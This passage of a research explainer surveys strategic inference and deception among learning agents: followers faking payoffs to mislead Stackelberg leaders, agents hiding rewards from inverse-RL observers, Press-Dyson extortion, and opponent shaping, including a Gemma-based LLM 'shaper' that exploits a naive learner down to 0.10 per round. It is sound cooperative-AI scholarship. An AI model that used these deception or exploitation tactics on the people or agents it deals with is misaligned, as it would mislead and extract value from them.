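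Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about the other player can lead selfish players to cooperate. In their main model, the column player thinks there is a small chance that the row player can only play tit-for-tat. A selfish row player then imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, because a single unprovoked defection would prove that it is selfish and end all cooperation. The column player also has a reason to cooperate, since it risks one bad round for the chance of many rounds of mutual cooperation.

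The ten-round game above is the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, with 1 subtracted from every payoff. For these payoffs, the proof by Kreps and colleagues guarantees that the row player imitates tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 5/*q* rounds remain, where *q* is the probability the column player assigns to tit-for-tat. With *q* = 10%, the threshold is 52 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the imitation lasts for at least the first 948. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so the imitation may last longer.

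The column player's estimate stays at 10% throughout these 948 rounds, because a selfish row player and a real tit-for-tat player behave identically in them.

The pretence can continue even when the other player sees through it. Suppose the column player knows that the row player is selfish, but the row player isn't sure whether the column player knows. The row player still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving the column player, and the column player acts as if deceived because it also benefits from the pretence.

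Tit-for-tat is a strategy, not a preference about single rounds, so Kreps and colleagues also considered doubts about the payoffs themselves, where a player might prefer mutual cooperation to defecting against a cooperator. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt and the other is known to be selfish, both defect throughout. If each player has doubts about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also never cooperate.

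Andreoni and Miller tested the main model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated up to round nine and never in round ten. This also fits the pattern, but it doesn't show why Gemini cooperated.

### Misleading an agent that commits first

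Deception can do more damage when an agent learns about another and then commits to a policy based on what it learned. Game theorists study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a policy, which may be random, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. To choose well, the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. It can learn them by watching how the follower responds to different policies, but the follower can respond as if it had other payoffs.

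Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) call this imitative deception in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*. In one of their examples, a defender can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher chooses one to attack. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices, so the defender thinks the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Defender | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
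|---|---|---|---|
| **Patrols area 1, poacher attacks area 1** | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Patrols area 1, poacher attacks area 2** | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Patrols area 2, poacher attacks area 1** | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Patrols area 2, poacher attacks area 2** | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Type A cares most about area 1, so the defender does best against it by patrolling that area 75% of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. The poacher attacks area 1, under the usual assumption that followers break ties in the leader's favour, and the defender earns 0.5. Against type B, the defender does best by dividing its time equally, and earns 0.

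If a type A poacher behaves like type B, the defender patrols area 1 only half the time. The poacher then earns 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 from attacking area 1 instead of 0, and the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. Type B gains nothing by imitating type A, so the defender sees type B behaviour from both types.

A follower's deception can also help the leader. Suppose the leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma commits to a probability of cooperating before the follower moves. An openly selfish follower will defect, so the leader defects too and both get 1. If the follower instead acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 4.01 to it rather than 3, the leader commits to cooperating about 99% of the time, which is just enough to make a follower with those preferences cooperate. If the follower then cooperates, as its faked preferences imply, both earn about 3.

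The follower shouldn't exaggerate too much. If it acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 5, the leader needs to cooperate only half the time to secure the follower's cooperation. The leader then earns 3.5 and the follower 1.5.

### How much can a follower gain by faking?

In the poaching example, the follower can only imitate a type on the leader's list. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower fake any payoffs in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. They prove that the follower can bring about any combination of a leader policy and a follower action that gives the leader at least its safety value, the most it can guarantee itself.

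The follower can do this by posing as an enemy. In this construction, it fakes its payoffs for some of its other actions by reversing the sign of the leader's payoffs. The leader therefore expects the follower to hurt it if it tries to get more than the follower wants it to have.

One of their examples amounts to dividing a payoff of 1. The leader proposes a split, and the follower either accepts it or takes a fallback worth α, which leaves the leader with nothing. If α = 0.1 and the leader knows this, it offers the follower 0.1 and keeps 0.9. If the follower acts as if its fallback were worth 0.99, the leader offers 0.99 and keeps 0.01.

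In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same theorem limits the follower to mutual cooperation at best. The leader's safety value is 1, so the follower can't get the leader to cooperate while the follower defects. A leader's protection against this kind of deception therefore depends on how much it can guarantee itself without the follower's help.

Sometimes the fake payoffs leave the leader with several equally good policies, and it may not choose the one the follower wants. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can usually avoid this problem by accepting a loss as small as it likes. This works when the leader has only one best response to each follower action. The follower can compute the fake payoffs in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game.

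These results apply when the follower knows the leader's payoffs exactly and the leader takes all behaviour at face value. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how a leader should respond if the follower can choose any fake payoffs, and say that computing the leader's best policy appears very challenging.

### What can a leader do if it expects deception?

The simplest defence is for the leader to use the same policy for every type of follower, whatever the follower's behaviour suggests. The follower then gains nothing by pretending, but the leader also loses the benefit of learning the follower's preferences. In the poaching example, the best such policy is to patrol each area half the time, which earns the leader 0.

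Gan and colleagues propose that the leader instead announce a menu that specifies in advance how it will treat each type it might identify. In the example, the defender still patrols area 1 for 75% of the time if the poacher behaves like type A, but just over half the time if it behaves like type B. Type B now prefers to attack area 2, so a type A poacher posing as type B must attack area 2 as well. This would earn it −1/3, less than the 0 it gets by being honest.

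| | Against type A | Against type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest poacher** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Deceptive poacher, trusting defender** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Deceptive poacher, one policy for both types** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Menu that makes honesty pay** | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The menu recovers almost everything the defender loses to deception, but only if the poacher has to keep acting like the type it imitates. If a type A poacher could stop imitating another type once the patrols were fixed, it would attack area 1 and earn about 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work.

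Finding a good menu can also be difficult. When there are many types, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best menu in every game unless P = NP. The calculation is manageable if the number of types is small and fixed, or if the leader insists on a menu that makes honesty the best choice and can choose at random between several arrangements for each type. In a second patrol example with three types, this extra randomness raised the defender's average payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

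In simulations with randomly generated games, a leader that trusted a deceptive follower usually earned nearly as much as with an honest one. Gan and colleagues suggest that some of the deception helped the leader, which offset the harm from the rest. The leader's loss grew with the number of follower types, and deception also made a clearer difference when those types varied in how strongly their interests conflicted with the leader's. The small average loss in random games is therefore little reassurance in a setting like poaching, where the players' interests inherently conflict.

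A leader can also ask for what economists call a costly signal, which is evidence that an agent would lose more by faking than it would gain. Suppose the reciprocator in the ten-round example gives only to agents that first make it a large gift. A selfish agent can earn 21 by making the gift and then pretending to reciprocate, so the gift must reduce the giver's payoff by more than 21 to deter it. An agent with *w* = 1 would still make the gift if the reciprocator gained more than the giver lost. But an honest partner earns only 20 from all ten rounds, so one that reciprocates only for its own benefit would refuse too.

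### Inference as a game against an informed opponent

An agent may have to infer an opponent's goal while the opponent is pursuing it. Suppose an attacker wants the data on one of two servers, and the defender thinks each server is equally likely to be the target. In each of ten rounds, the attacker attacks one server and the defender guards one. The attacker earns 1 point in each round where it attacks the server it wants and the defender guards the other.

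If the attacker attacks the server it wants in the first round, it earns 0.5 on average, but a defender that expects this then knows the target and guards it for the rest of the game. To hide its goal, the attacker has to waste half of its first nine attacks, on average, by choosing servers at random. If it then attacks its real target in the tenth round, it earns 9 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 2.75 on average over the game, whatever the defender does.

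A defender that trusted the first attack and guarded that server from then on would do much worse. The attacker could attack the wrong server first and then earn 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this kind of problem as a zero-sum Markov game in which only the attacker knows the reward function. The defender knows the possible goals, which they call intents, and how likely each one is at the start. Both players see the states and each other's actions. If the attacker takes action *a* in state *s*, the probability of each intent θ changes from *b*(θ) to

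*b*′(θ) = π(*a* | *s*, θ) × *b*(θ) / (sum of π(*a* | *s*, θ′) × *b*(θ′) over all intents θ′)

This is Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian IRL, except that π is now the attacker's equilibrium policy, which takes into account what each action reveals. If the policy is the same for every intent, as in the first nine rounds of the server example, the probabilities don't change.

This formula requires the defender to know the attacker's policy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having the defender solve a related "dual" game, in which the attacker chooses its own intent and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps one number for each intent and updates these numbers using only the actions and states it observes. A policy that is optimal for the defender in the dual game is also optimal in the original one. Exact solutions are impractical, so the algorithm approximates both players'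 policies by solving a series of linear programs.

The method was tested in simulated computer networks, each a random graph with 6 to 10 nodes. A node represents a condition, such as access to a machine, and a link represents an exploit that succeeds with some probability. At each step, the attacker chose which exploits to try, and the defender chose which to block. The attacker's rewards depended on its hidden intent, and each player's actions reduced its own reward.

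The attacker earned less against this defence than against one based on multi-agent IRL, which infers rewards from earlier demonstrations and then treats them as fixed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacker "can only deceive for so long", because it eventually has to pursue its real goal. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from anticipating deception, since the new defence also kept learning during the attack and the other did not. The networks were also small, with at most 64 states.

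Ordinary IRL is still used for this purpose. *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a Bayesian version to attackers' behaviour. This is reasonable if attackers don't know or care that anyone is studying their preferences, but a deceptive attacker could exploit it.

### Hiding rewards from an inverse learner

Recent work has also taken the side of the agent under observation. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, describe three ways to mislead an adversary that uses IRL:

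- Diversionary deception leads the adversary to any false conclusion. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for behaving differently from its honest policy.
- Targeted deception leads to a particular false conclusion. The agent pays a penalty for departing from the behaviour that would suggest it.
- Equivocal deception makes a real goal and a false one look equally likely. The agent pays a penalty for visiting one more often than the other.

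A parameter β, unrelated to Rossi's β, sets the size of the bonus or penalty. Kim and colleagues prove that the largest possible loss of reward grows in proportion to β, so a designer can choose β based on how much reward to risk.

In the simulations, a network had five machines, some real and some decoys. The adversary watched the machines, inferred their rewards and attacked the one that seemed most important. The table shows how often an adversary using a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL found the one real machine under diversionary deception. An adversary that guessed at random would find it in 20 of 100 runs.

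| β | Runs in which the adversary found the real machine, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **0 to 0.3** | 100 at each value |
| **0.4 and 0.5** | 0 at each value |
| **0.6** | 5 |
| **0.7** | 2 |
| **0.8** | 0 |
| **0.9** | 42 |
| **1** | 22 |

Deception had no effect up to β = 0.3 and worked completely at 0.4. But with more deception, at β = 0.9, the adversary found the real machine about twice as often as it would have by guessing.

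With all three kinds of deception, the system kept at least 98% of the reward it could have earned honestly. The loss was small partly because the decoys' rewards were only 1% as large as those of the real machines, so the system could make the decoys behave oddly while giving up almost no reward. In the server example, where the attacker could mislead only through its own attacks, it lost much more reward by hiding.

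The adversary also didn't suspect deception. If it had known that the system was using β = 0.4, it could have ruled out the machine that looked most important, since that was never the real one. Kim and colleagues tested three IRL algorithms, but they didn't test an adversary that adapts to the deception, as Zhang and colleagues' defender does.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how an agent can hide its reward function without suggesting a particular false one. An adversary looks for all the reward functions that could explain the agent's choices. The agent changes those choices as little as possible so that its true reward function only just explains them. A coefficient from 0 to 1 sets how much the agent hides. At 0 it hides nothing, and at 1 the true function lies on the edge of the set of possible explanations,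 so an adversary that picks one from the middle will be wrong.

### Should agents make their preferences easy to read?

Agents that hide their preferences can miss chances to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of two researchers choosing what to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem and would like to collaborate on it. The other is happy with any problem as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know what the first prefers, they may work on different problems, which neither wants.

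Knowing another agent's preferences also makes it easier to threaten that agent. If blue knows that red loves pears, it can leave them for red or threaten to trample them unless red stays away from the apples. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that work on understanding others may improve coercion as well as cooperation.

In bargaining, keeping preferences secret can help one side or hurt both. Suppose the leader in the earlier division game knows only that the follower's fallback is worth either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Offering 0.1 earns the leader 0.9 half the time, or 0.45 on average, while offering 0.5 always earns 0.5. The leader therefore offers 0.5, and a follower whose fallback is worth only 0.1 gains 0.4 by keeping that secret.

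If the follower's fallback could be 0.1 or 0.6, the leader does better by offering 0.1, which earns it 0.45 on average, than by offering 0.6, which earns it 0.4. A follower with the high fallback then refuses, although both agents could have gained from a division that gave the follower 0.7. The follower can't solve this by stating its fallback, because a follower with the low fallback would make the same claim.

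*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the same problem in the market for used cars. The seller of a good car wants the buyer to know its condition, but the buyer can't trust the seller's word and may refuse to buy. Some evidence also suggests that AI agents exploit knowing more than the other side. In the bargaining experiments of *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), large differences in information led to exploitation, while moderate ones could make the market fail.

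Whether an agent benefits from being easy to read also depends on what others would learn about it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish opponent that plans ahead cooperates with a known tit-for-tat player but exploits a known unconditional cooperator. Kind agents therefore have a reason to hide how kind they are, while reciprocators have a reason to make their policy obvious. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists clarity as one of the properties that make tit-for-tat successful.

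It also argues that widespread improvements in cooperative ability probably do more good than harm. If everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both improve. Gains in cooperation add up, because each agent benefits when its partners cooperate better. But this argument depends on the improvements being widely shared. If only blue learns to infer preferences, red gets no matching ability to resist threats or bargain harder.

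Favouring tools that help honest agents more than deceptive ones can reduce the conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. For example, a mediator could check the follower's fallback and confirm only that it is above 0.5, which would rule out an offer of 0.1. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that AI systems may be able to inspect each other's source code, which would give them a basis for trust that people don't have.

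## What happens when both agents infer and adapt?

An opponent that learns from its rewards keeps changing its policy while the agent tries to estimate that policy. The agent's behaviour affects what the opponent learns, so a correct estimate can become wrong because the agent acted on it.

Suppose blue discovers that red cooperates unconditionally in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.9, and starts defecting every round. Blue would earn 40 if red never changed. But if red learns from its losses, and its probability of cooperating falls by a tenth of its current value each round, blue earns only 25.8, less than the 30 from mutual cooperation. Exploiting red beats mutual cooperation only if the probability falls by less than about 5.6% per round.

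Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, show that whether a learner becomes more or less cooperative depends on how strongly the other agent reciprocates. Each agent in their model has one probability of cooperating after the other agent has cooperated, and another for after it has defected. The first probability minus the second is the agent's degree of reciprocity, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always-cooperate and always-defect. If red adjusts its policy to raise its own average payoff, it becomes more cooperative when blue's degree of reciprocity is above *c*/*b* and less cooperative when it is below. Here *c* is the payoff red gives up by cooperating and *b* is the payoff red gains when blue cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, *c*/*b* is 1/3.

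If blue always cooperates, its degree of reciprocity is 0, so red learns to defect. Two "naive learners", which treat each other as fixed parts of the environment, usually end up defecting for the same reason. If they start with random probabilities, their degree of reciprocity averages 0, so each tends to learn to defect.

A preference model is also more useful to an exploiter when the opponent learns. Blue can exploit a fixed policy just by predicting red's actions, but to exploit a learner, blue also has to predict how red's policy will change, which depends on red's rewards. The Bayesian Reciprocator considers what red believes, but it assumes that red's type stays the same.

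### Extorting an opponent that adapts

A player can profit from an opponent's learning by choosing a fixed strategy and waiting for the opponent to adapt to it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some of these strategies guarantee the player a larger share of the gains from cooperation. They call this extortion.

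In one of their strategies for the payoffs used here, the extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after the opponent cooperates and always defects after the opponent defects. The table shows long-run average payoffs per round, without discounting.

| Opponent | Extorter's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| **Cooperates at random half the time** | 2.2 | 1.4 |
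| **Always defects** | 1 | 1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1 |
| **The same extortion strategy** | 1 | 1 |

Each time the opponent cooperates, it gives up 1 and can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in return, so it does best by always cooperating. Whatever the opponent does, the extorter's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the opponent's gain. Press and Dyson prove that an opponent can't escape this kind of relation by remembering more of the game or by changing its strategy quickly.

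The extorter has to cooperate at least a third of the time after the opponent cooperates, because otherwise the opponent would earn more by defecting. If it cooperated only slightly more often than that, the extorter would earn almost 3.67 and the opponent barely more than 1.

The extorter also has to be right about what the opponent wants. If the opponent gave up 2 instead of 1 by cooperating, an expected return of 1.8 wouldn't be enough, and a selfish learner would learn to defect. An opponent that dislikes being behind might also refuse, because if it counts each unit it is behind as a loss of more than 0.5, it prefers mutual defection to the outcome in the table, where it gets 1.8 and the extorter gets 3.4.

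An opponent that realises the extorter might change its strategy has another reason to refuse. Defecting reduces the opponent's payoff by 0.8 per round and the extorter's by 2.4, which may persuade the extorter to accept a fairer split. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if the extorter will not reconsider its strategy, so the extorter's advantage comes from being committed while the opponent adapts.

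Extorters do badly against each other, as the last row of the table shows. *The Art of War* cites work by Adami and Hintze, who found that strategies in this family are generally unstable in evolving populations but can succeed if they recognise their opponents and play differently against their own kind.

### Learning that anticipates the opponent's learning

An extorter waits for its opponent to adapt. An agent can also account for its opponent's next update when changing its own policy, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, the first well-known method for doing this.

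Let θ_b and θ_r be the numbers that define blue's and red's policies, and let V_b and V_r be their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ_b in the direction that raises V_b while red's policy stays the same. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V_b as it will be after red has taken one naive learning step. Its update is

change in θ_b = δ × ∂V_b/∂θ_b + δη × (∂V_b/∂θ_r) × (∂²V_r/∂θ_b∂θ_r)

where δ is blue's step size and η is the step size that blue assumes for red. The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∂V_b/∂θ_r measures how much a change in red's policy would help blue, and the second derivative measures how a change in blue's policy would alter red's next step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term pushes blue to reciprocate, because this makes red's next step more cooperative.

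To compute the update, blue has to know red's policy parameters and rewards. It needs the rewards to calculate V_r, which it uses to work out which way red will move. Blue also assumes that red is a naive learner with step size η.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, so both did better than naive learners did against each other.

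"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests a version of LOLA that estimates the opponent's policy from its actions. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could see each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to estimate them. Agents that ignored colour would average 50%. The version that estimated parameters still used the opponent's rewards to predict how the opponent would learn.

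A LOLA agent misjudges its opponent when that opponent also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), each agent pushes ahead, assuming the other will give way. *LOQA* (2024) describes the 2018 paper's remedy as a blend of LOLA and a more stable update that anticipates the opponent's learning without trying to influence it.

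### Shaping with less knowledge of the opponent

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) trains an agent without a formula for how its opponent learns. The agent plays against the opponent through many complete training runs and learns which behaviour earns the most reward over a whole run. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents trained this way discovered on their own extortion strategies like Press and Dyson's. But the agent must reset its opponent and train against it again, which a real rival is unlikely to allow.

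Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, avoid both requirements. Their agent, the Reciprocator, measures how much each of the opponent's actions changes its own expected return, compared with what the opponent would do on average. It keeps a running balance of the opponent's influence on it minus its own influence on the opponent. At each step, it gets a bonus:

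bonus = balance × influence of its own action on the opponent's return

The agent gains by helping the opponent when the balance is positive and by harming it when the balance is negative. Suppose the balance is 1.5 and the agent has been cooperating half the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Considering only the current round, cooperating gives the opponent 1.5 more than average and defecting gives it 1.5 less. The bonus is 2.25 for cooperating and −2.25 for defecting, and this difference of 4.5 easily outweighs the reward of 1 the agent gives up by cooperating. A learning opponent repeats its helpful actions because they bring it higher returns.

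The method doesn't require knowledge of how the opponent learns, but it still assumes that every agent can see the others' rewards. If an agent had to infer those rewards, a wrong estimate could make it punish a partner it was supposed to reward.

The table shows what happened when each method met a naive learner, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments.

| Agent paired with a naive learner | Agent's payoff | Naive learner's payoff |
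|---|---|---|
| **Another naive learner** | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA** | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| **Reciprocator** | −1.03 | −1.06 |

M-FOS kept almost all of the gain for itself, while the Reciprocator shared it nearly equally. When the two played each other, M-FOS earned −0.98 and the Reciprocator −1.06, so the Reciprocator was hard to extort.

The Reciprocator's cooperation was less steady when the agents learned from sampled games. As the naive learner became predictable, its actions differed less from its average behaviour, so the influence the Reciprocator measured fell towards zero. The Reciprocator then returned to pursuing its own reward and defected. The naive learner began to defect too, which made its influence measurable again, and cooperation returned.

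### Why can two extorters end up cooperating?

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces an agent that learns by trial and error to shape other agents' behaviour, without seeing their parameters, rewards or learning rules. The agent remembers many consecutive episodes. A naive opponent updates its policy after each episode, so the agent's memory contains evidence of how the opponent learns. The agent updates its own policy only after the whole sequence, so it learns to accept a loss now if that changes the opponent's later behaviour.

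The difficulty is giving each action the right amount of credit. An opponent that learns naively updates on a batch of parallel games, so one action in one game barely affects the update, but the update changes the opponent's behaviour in every game. The algorithm therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. Without this change, the same neural network failed to learn to cooperate.

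In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these learning-aware agents extorted naive learners. But when Meulemans and colleagues paired two agents that had learned extortion, further training made both cooperative.

Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold helps explain this result. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability 0.6 after the other cooperates and never after it defects. If neither changes, cooperation dies out and both earn 1. But their degree of reciprocity, 0.6, is above the threshold of 1/3, so each can raise its own payoff by becoming more cooperative, such as by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If both learn in small steps, both become more generous, but if only one learns, it becomes more generous toward an opponent that doesn't change.

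A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, though, because its members never saw another agent's policy change during a sequence and so couldn't learn that their own behaviour affects others' learning. Groups that also included naive learners cooperated. Playing against naive learners gave the learning-aware agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and playing against each other pushed them from extortion towards cooperation.

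Meulemans and colleagues also use this account to explain LOLA. Two LOLA agents learn to cooperate when they look only a few updates ahead, because each agent's predictions of the other's behavior are still roughly accurate. When they look 20 updates ahead, each plans as if the other were a naive learner that will give in to extortion, so both try to extort and do badly.

### Inferring the opponent within an episode

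These methods still separate agents that learn quickly from agents that watch them learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed this separation. Its agents use sequence models, neural networks that base each action on the history of the episode so far. Such a network can adapt to an opponent during an episode without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning, and training updates the weights between episodes. The same agent can therefore learn quickly within an episode and slowly across episodes.

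Each episode was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players received 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 2 and the cooperator received −1. A learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated "tabular" opponent, which had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

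Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms. The first was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that treats other agents as part of the environment. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The network starts with 200,000 games between tabular opponents. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and sets

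probability of action *a* ∝ (predicted probability of *a*) × exp(β × estimated return of *a*)

With β = 0.01, an action whose estimated return is 10 higher gains only about 10% in relative probability. The agent then plays 20,000 games with this slightly improved policy, retrains the network on all the games collected so far, and repeats the process for 30 phases. The network learns to predict the improved behaviour, so the small improvements accumulate over the phases.

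With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training made them defect instead:

- **Revealing the opponent.** The agents received the tabular opponent's probabilities, or a signal that they were facing another learner.
- **Removing the tabular opponents.** The agents trained only with another learning agent. For PPI, random sequences of actions also replaced the tabular games in the initial training.

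An agent that knows it is facing another learner can use a separate policy for that case. Because it has nothing to infer, it adapts less, which leaves the other agent less to exploit. Agents trained without varied opponents have no reason to learn to adapt.

Weis and colleagues then tested each step of their explanation separately:

1. They trained an agent only against tabular opponents. It learned to work out each opponent's strategy and move to a best response within the episode.
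2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C.
3. They paired two of these extorters and let both keep learning. Each drew the other towards cooperation within the episode, and training then reinforced the change.

The PPI extorter earned more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter did better, perhaps because its victim was easier to exploit. A2C was less reliable in the third step, where some pairs moved towards cooperation and then fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

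### How strong is the argument from mutual extortion?

Few of the tabular opponents reward cooperation, which counts against the simpler explanation that the agents learned to cooperate from them and then treated each other the same way. With the experiment's payoffs and probabilities drawn uniformly, always cooperating earns more in the long run than always defecting against only about 7% of these opponents. An agent that had learned only to respond to them would mostly have learned to defect. The agents did often defect once they had identified a tabular opponent that didn't play much like tit-for-tat.

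Behaviour early in mixed training also fits the extortion account. Both kinds of agent tried to extort their partner at the start of an episode, and cooperation rose afterwards. The third step of the account is the weakest, because some A2C pairs failed there even though A2C agents in the mixed group learned to cooperate. A possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that tabular opponents keep agents in the mixed group adaptable, whereas a pair of extorters training alone can lose the ability to adapt.

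Weis and colleagues also analyse where PPI training can settle. An agent's predictions determine its policy, and the policy affects the games it has to predict. They prove, under continuity and other technical assumptions, that there is a point where no agent can improve its predictions by making a small change to its network. The proof doesn't show that this point is cooperative or that training reaches it.

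They suggest the approach could extend to large language models, which already adapt in context and train on varied data. But the experiments used a small network and one symmetric game with two actions, and the agents inferred strategies rather than preferences.

### When does shaping leave one side exploited?

In Weis and colleagues' mixed group, the agents had the same network, training method and payoffs, and both could adapt. If only one agent can shape the other, the agent being shaped can do much worse than it would under Press and Dyson's extortion.

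*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the "shaper", saw counts of past outcomes across five episodes, updated only after all five, and aimed to maximise its total reward.

| | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
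|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner ended up far below the payoff of 1 that always defecting would have guaranteed. The shaper first kept the learner cooperating by cooperating part of the time, then slowly stopped cooperating. By then the learner almost always cooperated, so it probably defected too rarely to discover that defection paid better. Press and Dyson's extorter has to keep cooperation worthwhile for its opponent, but a shaper can take more from a learner that explores too little.

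The shaper's longer planning horizon seems essential to its advantage. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a summary of the current episode but kept its short-term objective, it didn't learn to shape its opponent, so the extra information alone didn't give the shaper its advantage.

Shaping also helped both sides when the shaper had no reason to exploit. In Stag Hunt, the shaper led the pair to hunt the stag in every run. In a modified Prisoner's Dilemma where the shaper valued mutual cooperation most, the naive learner earned 2.86. When the shaper instead valued the sum of both payoffs, the game's equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate and its partner to defect.

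Differences in learning speed can support either exploitation or cooperation. An extorter benefits from changing slowly, because its opponent then adapts to it rather than the reverse. But slow learners can preserve cooperation in a large group. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish learners with random initial strategies, in a game where cooperating gave the recipient twice what the cooperator gave up. When all had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives almost half of all defections.

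In both populations, the agents soon stopped forgiving defection. Where learning rates varied, slow learners were still highly reciprocal at that point, which gave the others a reason to cooperate. A slow extorter and a slow reciprocator both make others adapt to them, but the reciprocator doesn't insist on a larger share.

Agents that learn only from their own rewards can also be exploited. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) studies learning rules that lead a group to the outcome with the highest total reward. A single agent can exploit one such rule by switching to an algorithm that maximises its own reward. The paper also proves that no "completely uncoupled" rule, in which each agent uses only its own actions and rewards, can both guarantee the highest total reward and leave every agent without an incentive to deviate. An agent can deviate by following the shared rule as if its rewards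 were different, and the others can't detect this because they can't see its actual rewards.
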